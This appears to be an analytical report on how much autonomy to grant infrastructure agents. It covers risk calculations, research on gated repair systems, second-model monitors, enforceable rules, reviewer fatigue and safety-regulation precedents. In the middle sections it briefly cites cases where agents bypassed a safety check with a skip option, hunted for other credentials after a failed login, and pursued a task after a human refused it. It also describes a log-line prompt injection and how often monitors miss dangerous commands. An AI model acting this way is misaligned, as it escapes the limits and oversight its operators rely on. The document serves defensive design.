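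Some losses are also unacceptable to the people affected at any price. The company can replace a failed server, but it cannot buy back the only copy of a customer's records or undo an injury in a plant. If an analyst enters a large number for such a loss, the result depends more on that number than on anything the company has measured. It is usually more honest to set a limit on these losses first and then compare savings only among the options that stay within it.

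The people who bear the losses from an error are often not those who save money from faster work. At PocketOS, customers stood at rental counters without a booking, though they had gained nothing from the agent's work. If an outage of the fleet costs the server company $2 million and its customers another $6 million, counting the customers' losses lowers the acceptable extra chance of an outage per update from 0.001 to 0.00025 per cent. Contracts can make the company bear part of its customers' losses. Google, for example, may back the availability targets of its business services with penalties, because an outage also stops work at every firm that depends on them.

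The calculation so far leaves out the harm from delay, which keeps servers without a security fix open to intruders. Suppose the agent gets a fix onto all 400 servers seven days sooner than the technicians would, and a break-in would cost $2 million. If the chance of a break-in is 0.01 per cent a day while the flaw is open, the earlier fix is worth $1,400, or $3.50 per server, which hardly changes the result. If criminals are already using the flaw and the chance is 1 per cent a day, the earlier fix is worth $140,000, or $350 per server. The acceptable extra chance of failure within one group then rises from 0.4 to 7.4 per cent.

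Urgent security fixes could therefore reasonably have a faster procedure than routine updates. But somebody has to decide what counts as urgent, and if Rasmussen is right, more and more updates would probably qualify over time. Even for urgent fixes, the limit for a failure of the whole fleet rises only from 0.001 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, so urgency is a much better reason to shorten the pause between groups than to update every server at once.

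### GuardedAct

A company can also let software decide which of an agent's actions run immediately and which wait for a person. Cai, Yu and colleagues tested one such system, GuardedAct, in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, a preprint from September 2026. GuardedAct repairs applications made of many small services that call one another.

A language model receives a diagnosis of the fault, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements. It lists possible repairs of five kinds: restarting a service, draining it (moving its work elsewhere), shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct then tries each repair in a simplified copy of the application. The copy replays the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulation follows the repair's effects for 60 seconds.

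From the simulation, GuardedAct calculates the blast radius B of each repair *a*:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the target on the map. The weight w(s), from 0 to 1, reflects how much traffic the service receives, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated time that the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points or its slowest responses take over 50 per cent longer. For example, if a restart degrades a service of weight 0.8 for half the time and one of weight 0.5 for a tenth of the time, the blast radius is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45.

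The second formula gives the rollback confidence, which also takes account of how easily people can undo a repair:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r(a))

Here Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident, and r(a) is a fixed reversibility score for each kind of repair. Cai and colleagues set these scores using 30 hand-labelled recovery records. GuardedAct carries out the repair if RC reaches a threshold, normally 0.6, and otherwise passes it to a person. The last column below follows from the formula.

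| Kind of repair | Reversibility r | Runs without a person if its blast radius is |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size |
| Limiting the request rate | 0.45 | Up to 73% of the largest |
| Shifting traffic | 0.30 | Up to 57% of the largest |
| Draining a service | 0.20 | Up to 50% of the largest |
| Restarting a service | 0.10 | Up to 44% of the largest |

The researchers tried GuardedAct on a test application that imitates a social network. They ran 100 trials of each of five faults, including an overloaded processor, a memory leak and a wrong setting. They compared GuardedAct with a model that acted directly, a fixed set of rules, and a model that could choose only from the five kinds of repair but had no simulation or gate.

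| | Model acting directly | Fixed rules | Five kinds of repair, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful rollbacks | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

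GuardedAct did best on recovery and on damage, but more than half of each improvement came from a much simpler measure, limiting the model to five kinds of repair. That limit accounted for 14 of the 23.4 percentage points gained in recovery and 11.4 of the 20.4 points cut from damage. A company that cannot build a simulation could still limit repairs this way.

Moving the threshold changes the balance between speed and harm. When Cai and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12 per cent to below 2 per cent, but recovery also fell, from 94 to 65 per cent, and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5 to 80 per cent. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70. Across that range, harm stays below 4 per cent, recovery falls from 90 to 82 per cent, and the share of actions sent to people rises from 28 to 50 per cent.

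These figures do not fully agree with the rest of the results. The main comparison used a threshold of 0.6 and found damage of 5.2 per cent, rather than less than 4 per cent, and the paper does not explain how the harm rate differs from the damage rate. In another test, removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points. But at a threshold of 0.3, the gate held back only 5 per cent of actions and recovery was at its highest. It is hard to see how releasing that remaining 5 per cent could lower recovery so much.

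A more basic problem is that the rollback confidence compares each repair only with the others proposed for the same incident. A restart with a blast radius of 1 scores 0.91 and runs automatically if the largest blast radius in the list is 10, but it scores 0.10 and goes to a person if the largest is also 1. A restart with a blast radius of 4 scores 0.64 in the first list, so it runs although it would do four times as much damage as the one GuardedAct held back in the second. A model can also make its other suggestions look safer by adding one disastrous repair to the list. The server company could avoid this by dividing each blast radius by a fixed number, such as its margin of 40 servers.

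Under the formula, every configuration rollback also passes at every threshold the researchers tried, because its score cannot fall below 0.90, however many services it affects. Rollbacks are often safe, but an old configuration may contain a password that no longer works, and restoring it everywhere would lock every service out of its database.

Cai and colleagues do not report how long people took to review their share of the actions. GuardedAct's average recovery time is 8.8 seconds longer than that of the model limited to five kinds of repair, and the simulation alone takes 8.2 seconds, which leaves almost no time for human review. If each incident involved one action and each review added ten minutes, the average recovery time would rise from about one minute to four and a half.

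The experiment used a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A current model might propose fewer harmful repairs when acting directly, so GuardedAct's advantage could be smaller today. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one test application, and that a repair aimed at the wrong service can still run if it looks harmless in the simulation. Their experiment is reasonable evidence that checking a repair before it runs reduces damage, but not that 0.6 is the right threshold for another company.

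### When slow repair causes losses

People who favour faster agents argue that waiting for a person can be the more dangerous choice. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (June 2026), Malik, an engineer in Microsoft's Azure networking division, points out that a network failure can spread within seconds, while people need minutes or hours to investigate and repair it. He describes a set of agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. He reports that they resolve more than 90 per cent of incidents of well-understood kinds without a person, and have cut repair times by "two orders of magnitude", from hours to minutes.

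Malik compares against repairs that people carried out, but gives neither the number of incidents nor the actual times. If people handled a different mix of incidents, some of the difference would come from the difficulty of the work. An ordinary script that carries out known repairs would be a more demanding comparison, since a script can often handle well-understood failures. Malik also reports that unnecessary repairs made up less than 5 per cent of cases and that none affected customers. Without the number of cases, a reader cannot tell how much can be learned from this about rare failures.

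Even if the times are accurate, they do not show that approval was the slow part. Suppose a repair takes people three hours, mostly because someone has to wake up, log in and find the cause. An agent acting alone might finish in two minutes. If it prepared the repair and then waited ten minutes for a person to approve it, the work would take 12 minutes and still save 94 per cent as much time. That would be fast enough for most maintenance, but not for a failure that spreads within seconds.

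The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners favour caution. Their joint guidance, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. It also limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Malik's system blocks any action whose blast radius exceeds a set limit and passes it to a person. He also requires that agents be able to reverse every action. The positions differ mainly on how much evidence an agent needs before it may act alone when an action is urgent but hard to contain or undo. Few maintenance tasks are like this. Deleting old backups can almost always wait until morning, and an agent can disconnect one faulty server at once with little risk as long as enough others are working.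 Rerouting traffic for an entire region during a spreading failure is a much harder case, since either a wrong action or a late one could bring the network down.

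## Which limits still hold when the agent is wrong?

Faster updates are worthwhile only if a bad choice by the agent affects no more than one group of servers. The server company can try to ensure this by putting the limit in the agent's instructions, having a second model check each command, building the limit into the update service, or asking a technician to confirm each command before it runs.

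| Limit | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | The model misreads it, or other text outweighs it |
| Second model | Nothing, though it may catch most wrong commands | It misjudges the command or lacks the facts |
| Rule in separate software | No command that breaks the rule gets through that software | The rule has a gap, its data is wrong, or the agent has another route |
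| Confirmation by a person | Nothing runs until someone answers | The person approves without seeing the danger |

### Instructions and second models

An AI model generates each command from all the text it has received, including its instructions and the logs, tickets and web pages it has read. Models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives the example of a log line containing an instruction for any agent reading it to shut down a shop's checkout service. The paper's design is for agents that operate Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and is based on the assumption that an attacker may already control everything the agent does.

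Agents also overstep their instructions when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's incident log. In one, an agent reran a command that a safety check had stopped, using an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent whose login had failed searched configuration files for other keys, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. Instructions are still worth writing because an agent that knows a rule can choose a permitted action straight away instead of trying one that will be refused, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out.

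The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replaces most requests for approval with checks by a second model. Reading files and editing the current project need no check. Most other actions go to the second model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

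The check has two stages. A fast filter stops anything doubtful, and the model then reasons at greater length about what the filter stopped. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5 per cent, and the full check only 0.4 per cent. But the full check missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions, compared with 6.6 per cent for the filter alone. Anthropic measured the 17 per cent on only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

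Suppose the server agent sends 50 commands a month, one in 100 commands is wrong, and a second model misses 17 per cent of the wrong ones. If the second model is equally good at catching every kind of error, a wrong command would get through about once a year instead of every two months. But if the agent acts on a stale inventory, a checker built like Anthropic's would almost always approve the command, because it would see an order to update the servers and a matching command to update group 7.

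### From stakeholders to enforceable rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi et al., January 2026) describes how to turn a hazard analysis into rules that separate software can enforce. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why.

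Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected, here the user and the others invited to the meeting. They identify what each person values and define a loss as harm to it. The user values privacy and the other invitees value timely news, so the losses are disclosure and late notice. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. Here, the requirements are that emails must contain only essential details and that everyone invited must hear promptly about a change.

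Software cannot test for "essential" or "promptly", so the requirements must be made more exact. The privacy requirement becomes a rule on data flows. Details of an event are private from anyone not attending it, information derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The other requirement becomes a rule on the order of tool calls. After every change, the next calls must send one email to each person invited.

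Rules of this kind fall into four tiers:

| Tier | Calendar agent | Server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Putting private details in an email | Leaving fewer than 360 servers working |
| Required | Emailing everyone invited after a change | Testing every server in a group before starting the next |
| Allowed | Sending the first notice of a change | Installing an approved update on one of the 17 permitted groups |
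| Confirmed | Including private information that the user may want to share | Updating a group that holds customers' data |

To apply such rules, the software needs information about which data is private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool carry labels with this information, but a label can be wrong. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as writing files but also reports usage data. The paper proposes analysing a tool's code to find everything it can do, and then restricting those effects at each call. This check is stronger than a label, but it requires the cooperation of the tool's developers.

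Doshi and colleagues tested the calendar rules in a model, not on a running system. They described the agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser then tried every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were applied. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. This shows that the rules are consistent and close the leaks within the model. The search would miss a leak that needs a longer sequence or is caused by a wrong label. The researchers left the software that would intercept real tool calls for later work.

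### Three constraints for the server agent

The server company's most important constraint is easy to write as a rule. The update service accepts a command only if

working servers − servers already due to reboot − further working servers in the command ≥ 360

This rule depends on a live count rather than on a data flow or the order of calls. If the count is right, the rule holds whatever the agent believes about the servers.

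Requiring every server to pass a test before the next group starts is harder to enforce, because software can refuse a model's commands but cannot make the model send one. The company can solve this by having the update service run the test itself and refuse to start the next group until every server in the last one has passed. If the test never finishes, the updates stop, and the monitoring system alerts the technician on day 12 to any security fixes still missing.

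Some constraints cannot be stated exactly. Suppose the company lets the agent shorten the pause between groups, but only for urgent security fixes. Software can check that a fix has the label "urgent" and that the head of security added it, but not whether the fix really is urgent. The company could use a published severity score instead, but this would speed up the fix for a severe flaw in a feature the company never uses and delay the fix for a moderate flaw that criminals are already exploiting. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) finds the same difficulty in a rule against emailing personal data, since only a fallible judge can decide what counts as personal. The company can leave the judgement to the head of security and still enforce the limit of 360 servers and the test after each group, so that a wrong judgement does less harm.

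Most constraints may be easier to enforce than this. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found that ordinary software could enforce 74 per cent of the security and safety requirements in three sets of test tasks for agents, often just by checking the details of a call. However, the researchers themselves judged which requirements were enforceable, and the percentage does not show whether the remaining 26 per cent includes the requirements that guard against the worst losses.

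### Least privilege in practice

A rule limits an agent only if the agent can't bypass it. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. In Podala Narasimha's design for applying this on Kubernetes, the agent has no direct connection to the system it manages. It sends every request to a gateway, which passes permitted requests to separate programs that hold the credentials.

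These credentials expire quickly and work for only one service. If a key lasts 15 minutes, an agent that finds it in a file a week later can't use it. An agent acting for a person can do only what both of them are allowed to do. This rule would have prevented what reportedly happened at Amazon, where an agent inherited an engineer's overly broad role.

The gateway checks each call's details as well as the tool's name, because the same command can set a service to three running copies or to none. Kubernetes then applies its own rules, which still hold if someone gets past the gateway with a stolen key. The paper's sample rule for this stage forbids an agent from reducing a service to zero copies, but it would allow a cut from 50 copies to one. A better rule would state how many copies the service needs, as the server company does with its 360 servers.

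A fixed list of action types makes such checks much easier. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines one with separate roles for reading and writing. One part of its operations agent plans but cannot run commands, another runs read-only commands, and a third makes changes using only commands on an approved list. On a benchmark of 86 cloud operations tasks, AOI solved 66.3 per cent in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9 per cent for the best earlier system, so the restrictions did not stop it from doing useful work. AOI also manages memory differently, so the separation of roles may not explain the gain. The score does not measure how many harmful commands the list stopped, and an agent repairing a live system may not get five attempts.

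The server company could give its agent one account for reading the inventory and logs, and another that only lets it ask the update service to install an approved update on one group. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tools also remove passwords and keys from any text before the agent receives it.

The design also varies permissions by environment. Programmers try out changes in development, test them in staging and then release them to production, the live system.

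| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and applies it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | After approval |
| Delete | After approval | After approval | Forbidden |

Under this table, every installation on the 400 live servers would need approval. The server company has been more permissive with 17 of its groups because the update service limits the damage to one group at a time. The table does not include how much damage one action can do, so the same rule applies to restarting one server and restarting 400.

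When a call needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows a human reviewer the requester, the reason, the exact command and a preview of its effects. The gateway ties the approval to a fingerprint calculated from the tool and the details of the call, and the approval expires after a time. If a technician approves version 8.2 for group 7, the agent cannot use that approval for group 8.

The fingerprint covers the command but not the state of the servers, so the update service must still count the working servers after the approval. The command should also name an exact version, since "latest" may refer to a different version by the time the command runs.

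Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and evaluates the design by reasoning through four imagined incidents. The paper warns that rules in different places can become inconsistent, as happens in its own examples. The table lets an agent restart a service in development without asking, but the sample gateway code has no rule permitting this, so the gateway would refuse. The paper accepts that software cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise and leaves that judgement to people, which adds delay and fatigue.

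### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presents. They may just want the work done differently, but they evidently read plans more closely than single commands.

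A study for Anthropic measured attention directly by showing each of 1,053 paid testers a prompt for a clearly dangerous command while they worked on programming tasks. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than a technician would. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study measured people clicking through prompts during other work, which is very different from a careful review.

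Better information helps people recognize which requests to refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the full invoices.

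| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The command, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, linked to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of linking them is uncertain, because the data are consistent with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and people don't expect half of all requests to be unsafe.

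The agent must also not produce the display that the reviewer sees. People tend to accept what an automated system tells them (automation bias), especially when its summary sounds confident. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate recorder and linked each statement to the events behind it, so that the reviewer could check it. Ordinary prompts often show only a command. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, does not show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not made the effect clear.

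Writing rules in advance does not necessarily protect users better than approving each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions one at a time let through 40.3 per cent of the overreaching actions they were shown. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote a policy beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved step by step. Only 16 people were in the policy group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result is still a reason to be wary of rules that nobody has derived from an analysis or tested.

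### Review under growing workload

Reviewers may also approve an agent's work more often as they gain experience with it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

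Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that the reviewers had stopped looking as closely. But better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. It is also unclear whether a technician who approves every update is still checking them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company that follows Microsoft's advice and stops requiring confirmation for actions that staff consistently approve may be mistaking inattention for evidence that those actions are safe.

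Too many changes can overwhelm even attentive reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

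These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes. For every 100 changes made at the start, about 11 had no human review. Later, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, roughly nine times as many. People were reviewing more changes than before, but output had grown faster.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This finding does not rule out slower damage, because a fault may go unnoticed for months and engineers may repair it without reversing the change. The study also covers only one company, with unusually generous access to AI tools. The study's main lesson for the server company is to work out, before raising the number of updates, how many reviews its technicians can do.

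### When confirmation helps

Confirmation works best when requests are rare. A technician who had to confirm every command would see 50 requests a month. The company reduces this to seven or eight by requiring confirmation only for the three groups with customers' data. Reducing requests alone is not enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

The technician also needs information that does not come from the agent. His screen should show how many servers are working according to the monitoring system, the exact update, and whether the other two data groups have complete copies. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone.

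He also needs enough time, though not necessarily much. At 33 seconds each, even 50 decisions a month would take less than half an hour. Waiting for somebody to become available takes far longer, especially at night. The company can schedule routine updates of the data groups for working hours and let unanswered requests expire without changing anything.

Finally, the technician must be free to refuse an update. If his manager counts every overdue update against him, he has a reason to approve the doubtful ones. The agent must also be unable to get around a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the person could not tell whether it was still within the limit. On the 400 servers, the update service should record the refusal and reject any other command that would install the same update on the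 same group until a technician approves it.

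## What must be shown before a permission is granted, and who decides?

Even with firm limits in the update service, someone at the server company has to decide whether the agent may use it unattended. Chemical plants have a formal procedure called management of change, in which they review changes to equipment, software or procedures before making them. Letting an agent install updates that technicians used to install is such a change, even though the company buys no new machine.

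### Management of change

In the United States, management of change is a legal duty for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the rule in 1992, and the current text is in the online federal code, under eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The plant needs written procedures that address five matters before any change. The server company isn't bound by the rule but could use the same list:

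| Matter to address | For the server agent |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why an agent should send the command |
| Effect on safety and health | The hazard analysis |
| New operating procedures | Who checks that a group has come back, now that no technician is waiting for it |
| Time period | 90 days, after which the agent goes back to proposing |
| Authorisation | Who must sign |

Before the change takes effect, the plant must also inform and train everyone whose work it will affect. For larger modifications, a pre-startup review confirms that the equipment matches its design and that the procedures are ready. At the server company, somebody should check at this stage that the firewall logs have moved to a machine the agent cannot reach.

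The rule sets out the steps a plant must follow when deciding on a change, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify who must authorise the change. A plant could therefore complete every step and still approve a bad change.

A procedure that covers only equipment would miss the transfer of work from people to an agent. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, points to a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when personnel changes need management-of-change review. The author guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read it. If the server company later drops its night shift because the agent works at night, that is a separate change and needs its own review.

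### New model versions and "replacement in kind"

The OSHA rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A plant can replace a worn pump without a review if the new pump meets the same specification. If new versions of an AI model also counted as replacements in kind, the company could install each one as it came out without a review.

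The industrial standard for automatic safety systems, as quoted in the book *Safety Instrumented Systems*, explains the exemption as "like for like", which hardly describes a model that behaves differently. The argument for exempting the new version is that it reads the same inventory and sends the same kind of command through the same tool, so it satisfies any specification that describes only those connections. But a pump's specification covers the properties that matter for safety, such as pressure and material, and the company has no comparable specification for how a model chooses servers or responds to an outsider's order in the ticket queue. Better benchmark scores are no substitute for one, because a model can improve on average and get worse at one particular task.

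How much the company must review depends on which safeguards rely on the model. The limit of 360 working servers holds whichever model sends the command, but an error rate measured on the old version is no longer valid evidence. The company should treat a new version as a change. It can give that change a shorter review, in which it repeats the tests in the decision record and has the agent go back to proposing actions for a few weeks. Rewritten instructions deserve the same review because they can alter the agent's behaviour as much as a new model can.

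A supplier may also change a model without renaming it, and then nobody would know to start the review. If the supplier allows it, the company should lock the model to an exact version in its settings.

### From proposal to review

A request for a new permission can go through six stages, each of which leaves something open:

| Stage | On the 400 servers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The operations team describes the permission and the expected saving | Whether it is safe |
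| Hazard analysis | Analysts derive constraints and limits | How often the agent makes mistakes |
| Tests on a copy | Testers try to provoke each unsafe command | Whether the copy resembles the live system |
| Agent proposes, people act | Technicians compare the agent's plans with their own | What happens when the agent sets the pace |
| Limited grant | The agent updates two groups, then up to 17, for 90 days | How often rare failures occur |
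| Review | The company renews, narrows or ends the grant | How the agent will behave after the next change |

The proposal should explain why the job needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. An ordinary script could install approved updates one group at a time on a fixed schedule. The agent could still choose the updates and investigate failures, but the script would send the command, which would remove several of the hazard causes the company found in its analysis.

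While the agent can only propose plans, those plans are useful evidence if technicians judge them independently. The company already has months of approved proposals, but the technicians read each one before deciding what they would do, so some of the agreement may be deference. In a fair trial, the technician opens the agent's plan only after writing down which group he would update. Another person examines the disagreements, since the technician may be wrong.

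Even a careful trial of this kind tests only the agent's choices. The technician still decides when to start the next group, so the trial cannot show what the agent would do after a false "success" message.

The hot work permit in the OSHA rule is a useful precedent for the limited grant. A plant must issue this permit before anyone welds near a dangerous process, and it states the authorised dates and the object to be worked on. The agent's grant could likewise name the server groups and end after 90 days, when its credentials expire. If nobody makes a decision by then, the agent goes back to proposing actions. With an open-ended grant, the agent would carry on until someone noticed a problem and intervened.

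An end date on a permission is a safeguard only if technicians can still do the work themselves. Bilal and colleagues suggest regular manual exercises to maintain staff skills. They found no study focused on how people perform over months of working with an operations agent, so the right frequency for these exercises is a guess.

Plants covered by the OSHA rule must revalidate their hazard analyses at least every five years. That interval is too long for an agent whose model may change several times a year. The server company should review the permission at the end of each grant and whenever an assumption in the decision record stops being true. It should also count near misses. OSHA requires plants to investigate incidents that could reasonably have led to a catastrophe as well as those that did. For the server company, a near miss might be a command that the update service rejected because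 too few servers would have remained.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

The operations manager is well placed to propose the permission, because she knows the work and her team benefits. The agent would install 850 updates a month, saving $20 on each, or $17,000 in total. But if the whole fleet fails, most of the $2 million loss falls on other departments, and customers lose money too. If her department bears a tenth of the company's loss and she calculates the break-even point from its accounts alone, she will accept ten times too much risk. She could make this mistake in good faith, so she should not decide alone.

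Under the OSHA rule, a team with expertise in engineering and operations must analyse the hazards. At least one member must have experience of the process, and one must know the method of analysis. The employer must also consult its workers and give them access to the results. At the server company, the team could consist of a technician who installs updates, an engineer from the update service and somebody trained in STPA.

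The person who accepts the remaining risk should answer for delays as well as outages. A head of security who gets blamed for every outage but gets no credit for faster work has good reason to refuse too many requests, and refusals can leave security flaws unfixed for longer. An executive in charge of the whole service is a better choice. Her approval adds nothing unless she sees the failed tests and the analysts' disagreements. A company as small as PocketOS may have nobody independent of the team that wants the permission, but it could pay an outside engineer to review the request.

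The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risks. It adds that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Bilal and colleagues hold the organisation that deploys the agent responsible, including for the authority it grants the agent and for recovery when something goes wrong, so that organisation cannot leave permission decisions to the model's supplier.

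Revoking a permission should be much easier than granting it. The technician on duty should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone, while only the executive can restore the permission. A needless suspension costs about $570 a day in lost savings, much less than the $5,000 cost of one failed group.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. NSA (2026), the US National Security Agency's announcement of 30 April, summarises five classes of risk:

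| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | The account that installs updates can also delete firewall logs |
| Design and configuration | Poor setup leaves access open | A support agent relies on an old authorisation after an attacker has taken over one of its components |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent disables security updates to maximise uptime |
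| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents help to approve a payment, each with its own partial log |

The classes overlap, since the support agent in the second row also has too much access. An analyst can use the classes to check a finished list of hazards for gaps, but they don't provide a procedure for finding the hazards. The agencies recommend STPA for that, along with its security version, STPA-Sec, and CAST, a related method for investigating incidents.

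The agencies advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should start with clearly defined tasks and widen access in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce the agent's autonomy. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand. The agencies' examples of actions where an error could do serious harm include system resets, outgoing network traffic, and the deletion of critical records. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person had reviewed it. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, but this adds little if the agents share a model or a data source.

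The guidance does not define "low-risk", so it leaves the hardest part of the decision to the reader. But the agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By those criteria, the server company can argue that rebooting one group is low-risk, but only because it has tested its limits.

The guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices but does not rank them or report measurements of how much any of them reduces losses. It is best used as a source of questions to ask before granting a permission. The agencies say that current tests can overlook critical security problems and make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible".

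### What a run without failures proves

For ordinary mistakes, as opposed to deliberate attacks, a company can calculate what a successful trial shows. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company can then look for the highest failure rate at which such a run would still have a 5 per cent chance of happening:

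(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After *n* trials without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

This is why the company needs only 750 updates, or about three weeks' work, to support its break-even rate of 0.4 per cent for failures that stay within one group, but would need 25 years to support the rate of 0.001 per cent for failures of the whole fleet. Even a perfect agent would need the full 25 years, so a better model would not shorten the wait. The company can gather enough evidence in a practical time only by limiting how much of the fleet a single failure can affect.

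A test that allows no failures will also reject many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a quarter of the company's limit, has only a 47 per cent chance of completing 750 trials without a failure. The company can reject fewer good agents by running a longer test that allows a few failures. The upper bound on the failure rate after n trials is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, so two failures in 1,575 trials support a rate below 0.4 per cent. The same agent would pass that test about 79 per cent of the time.

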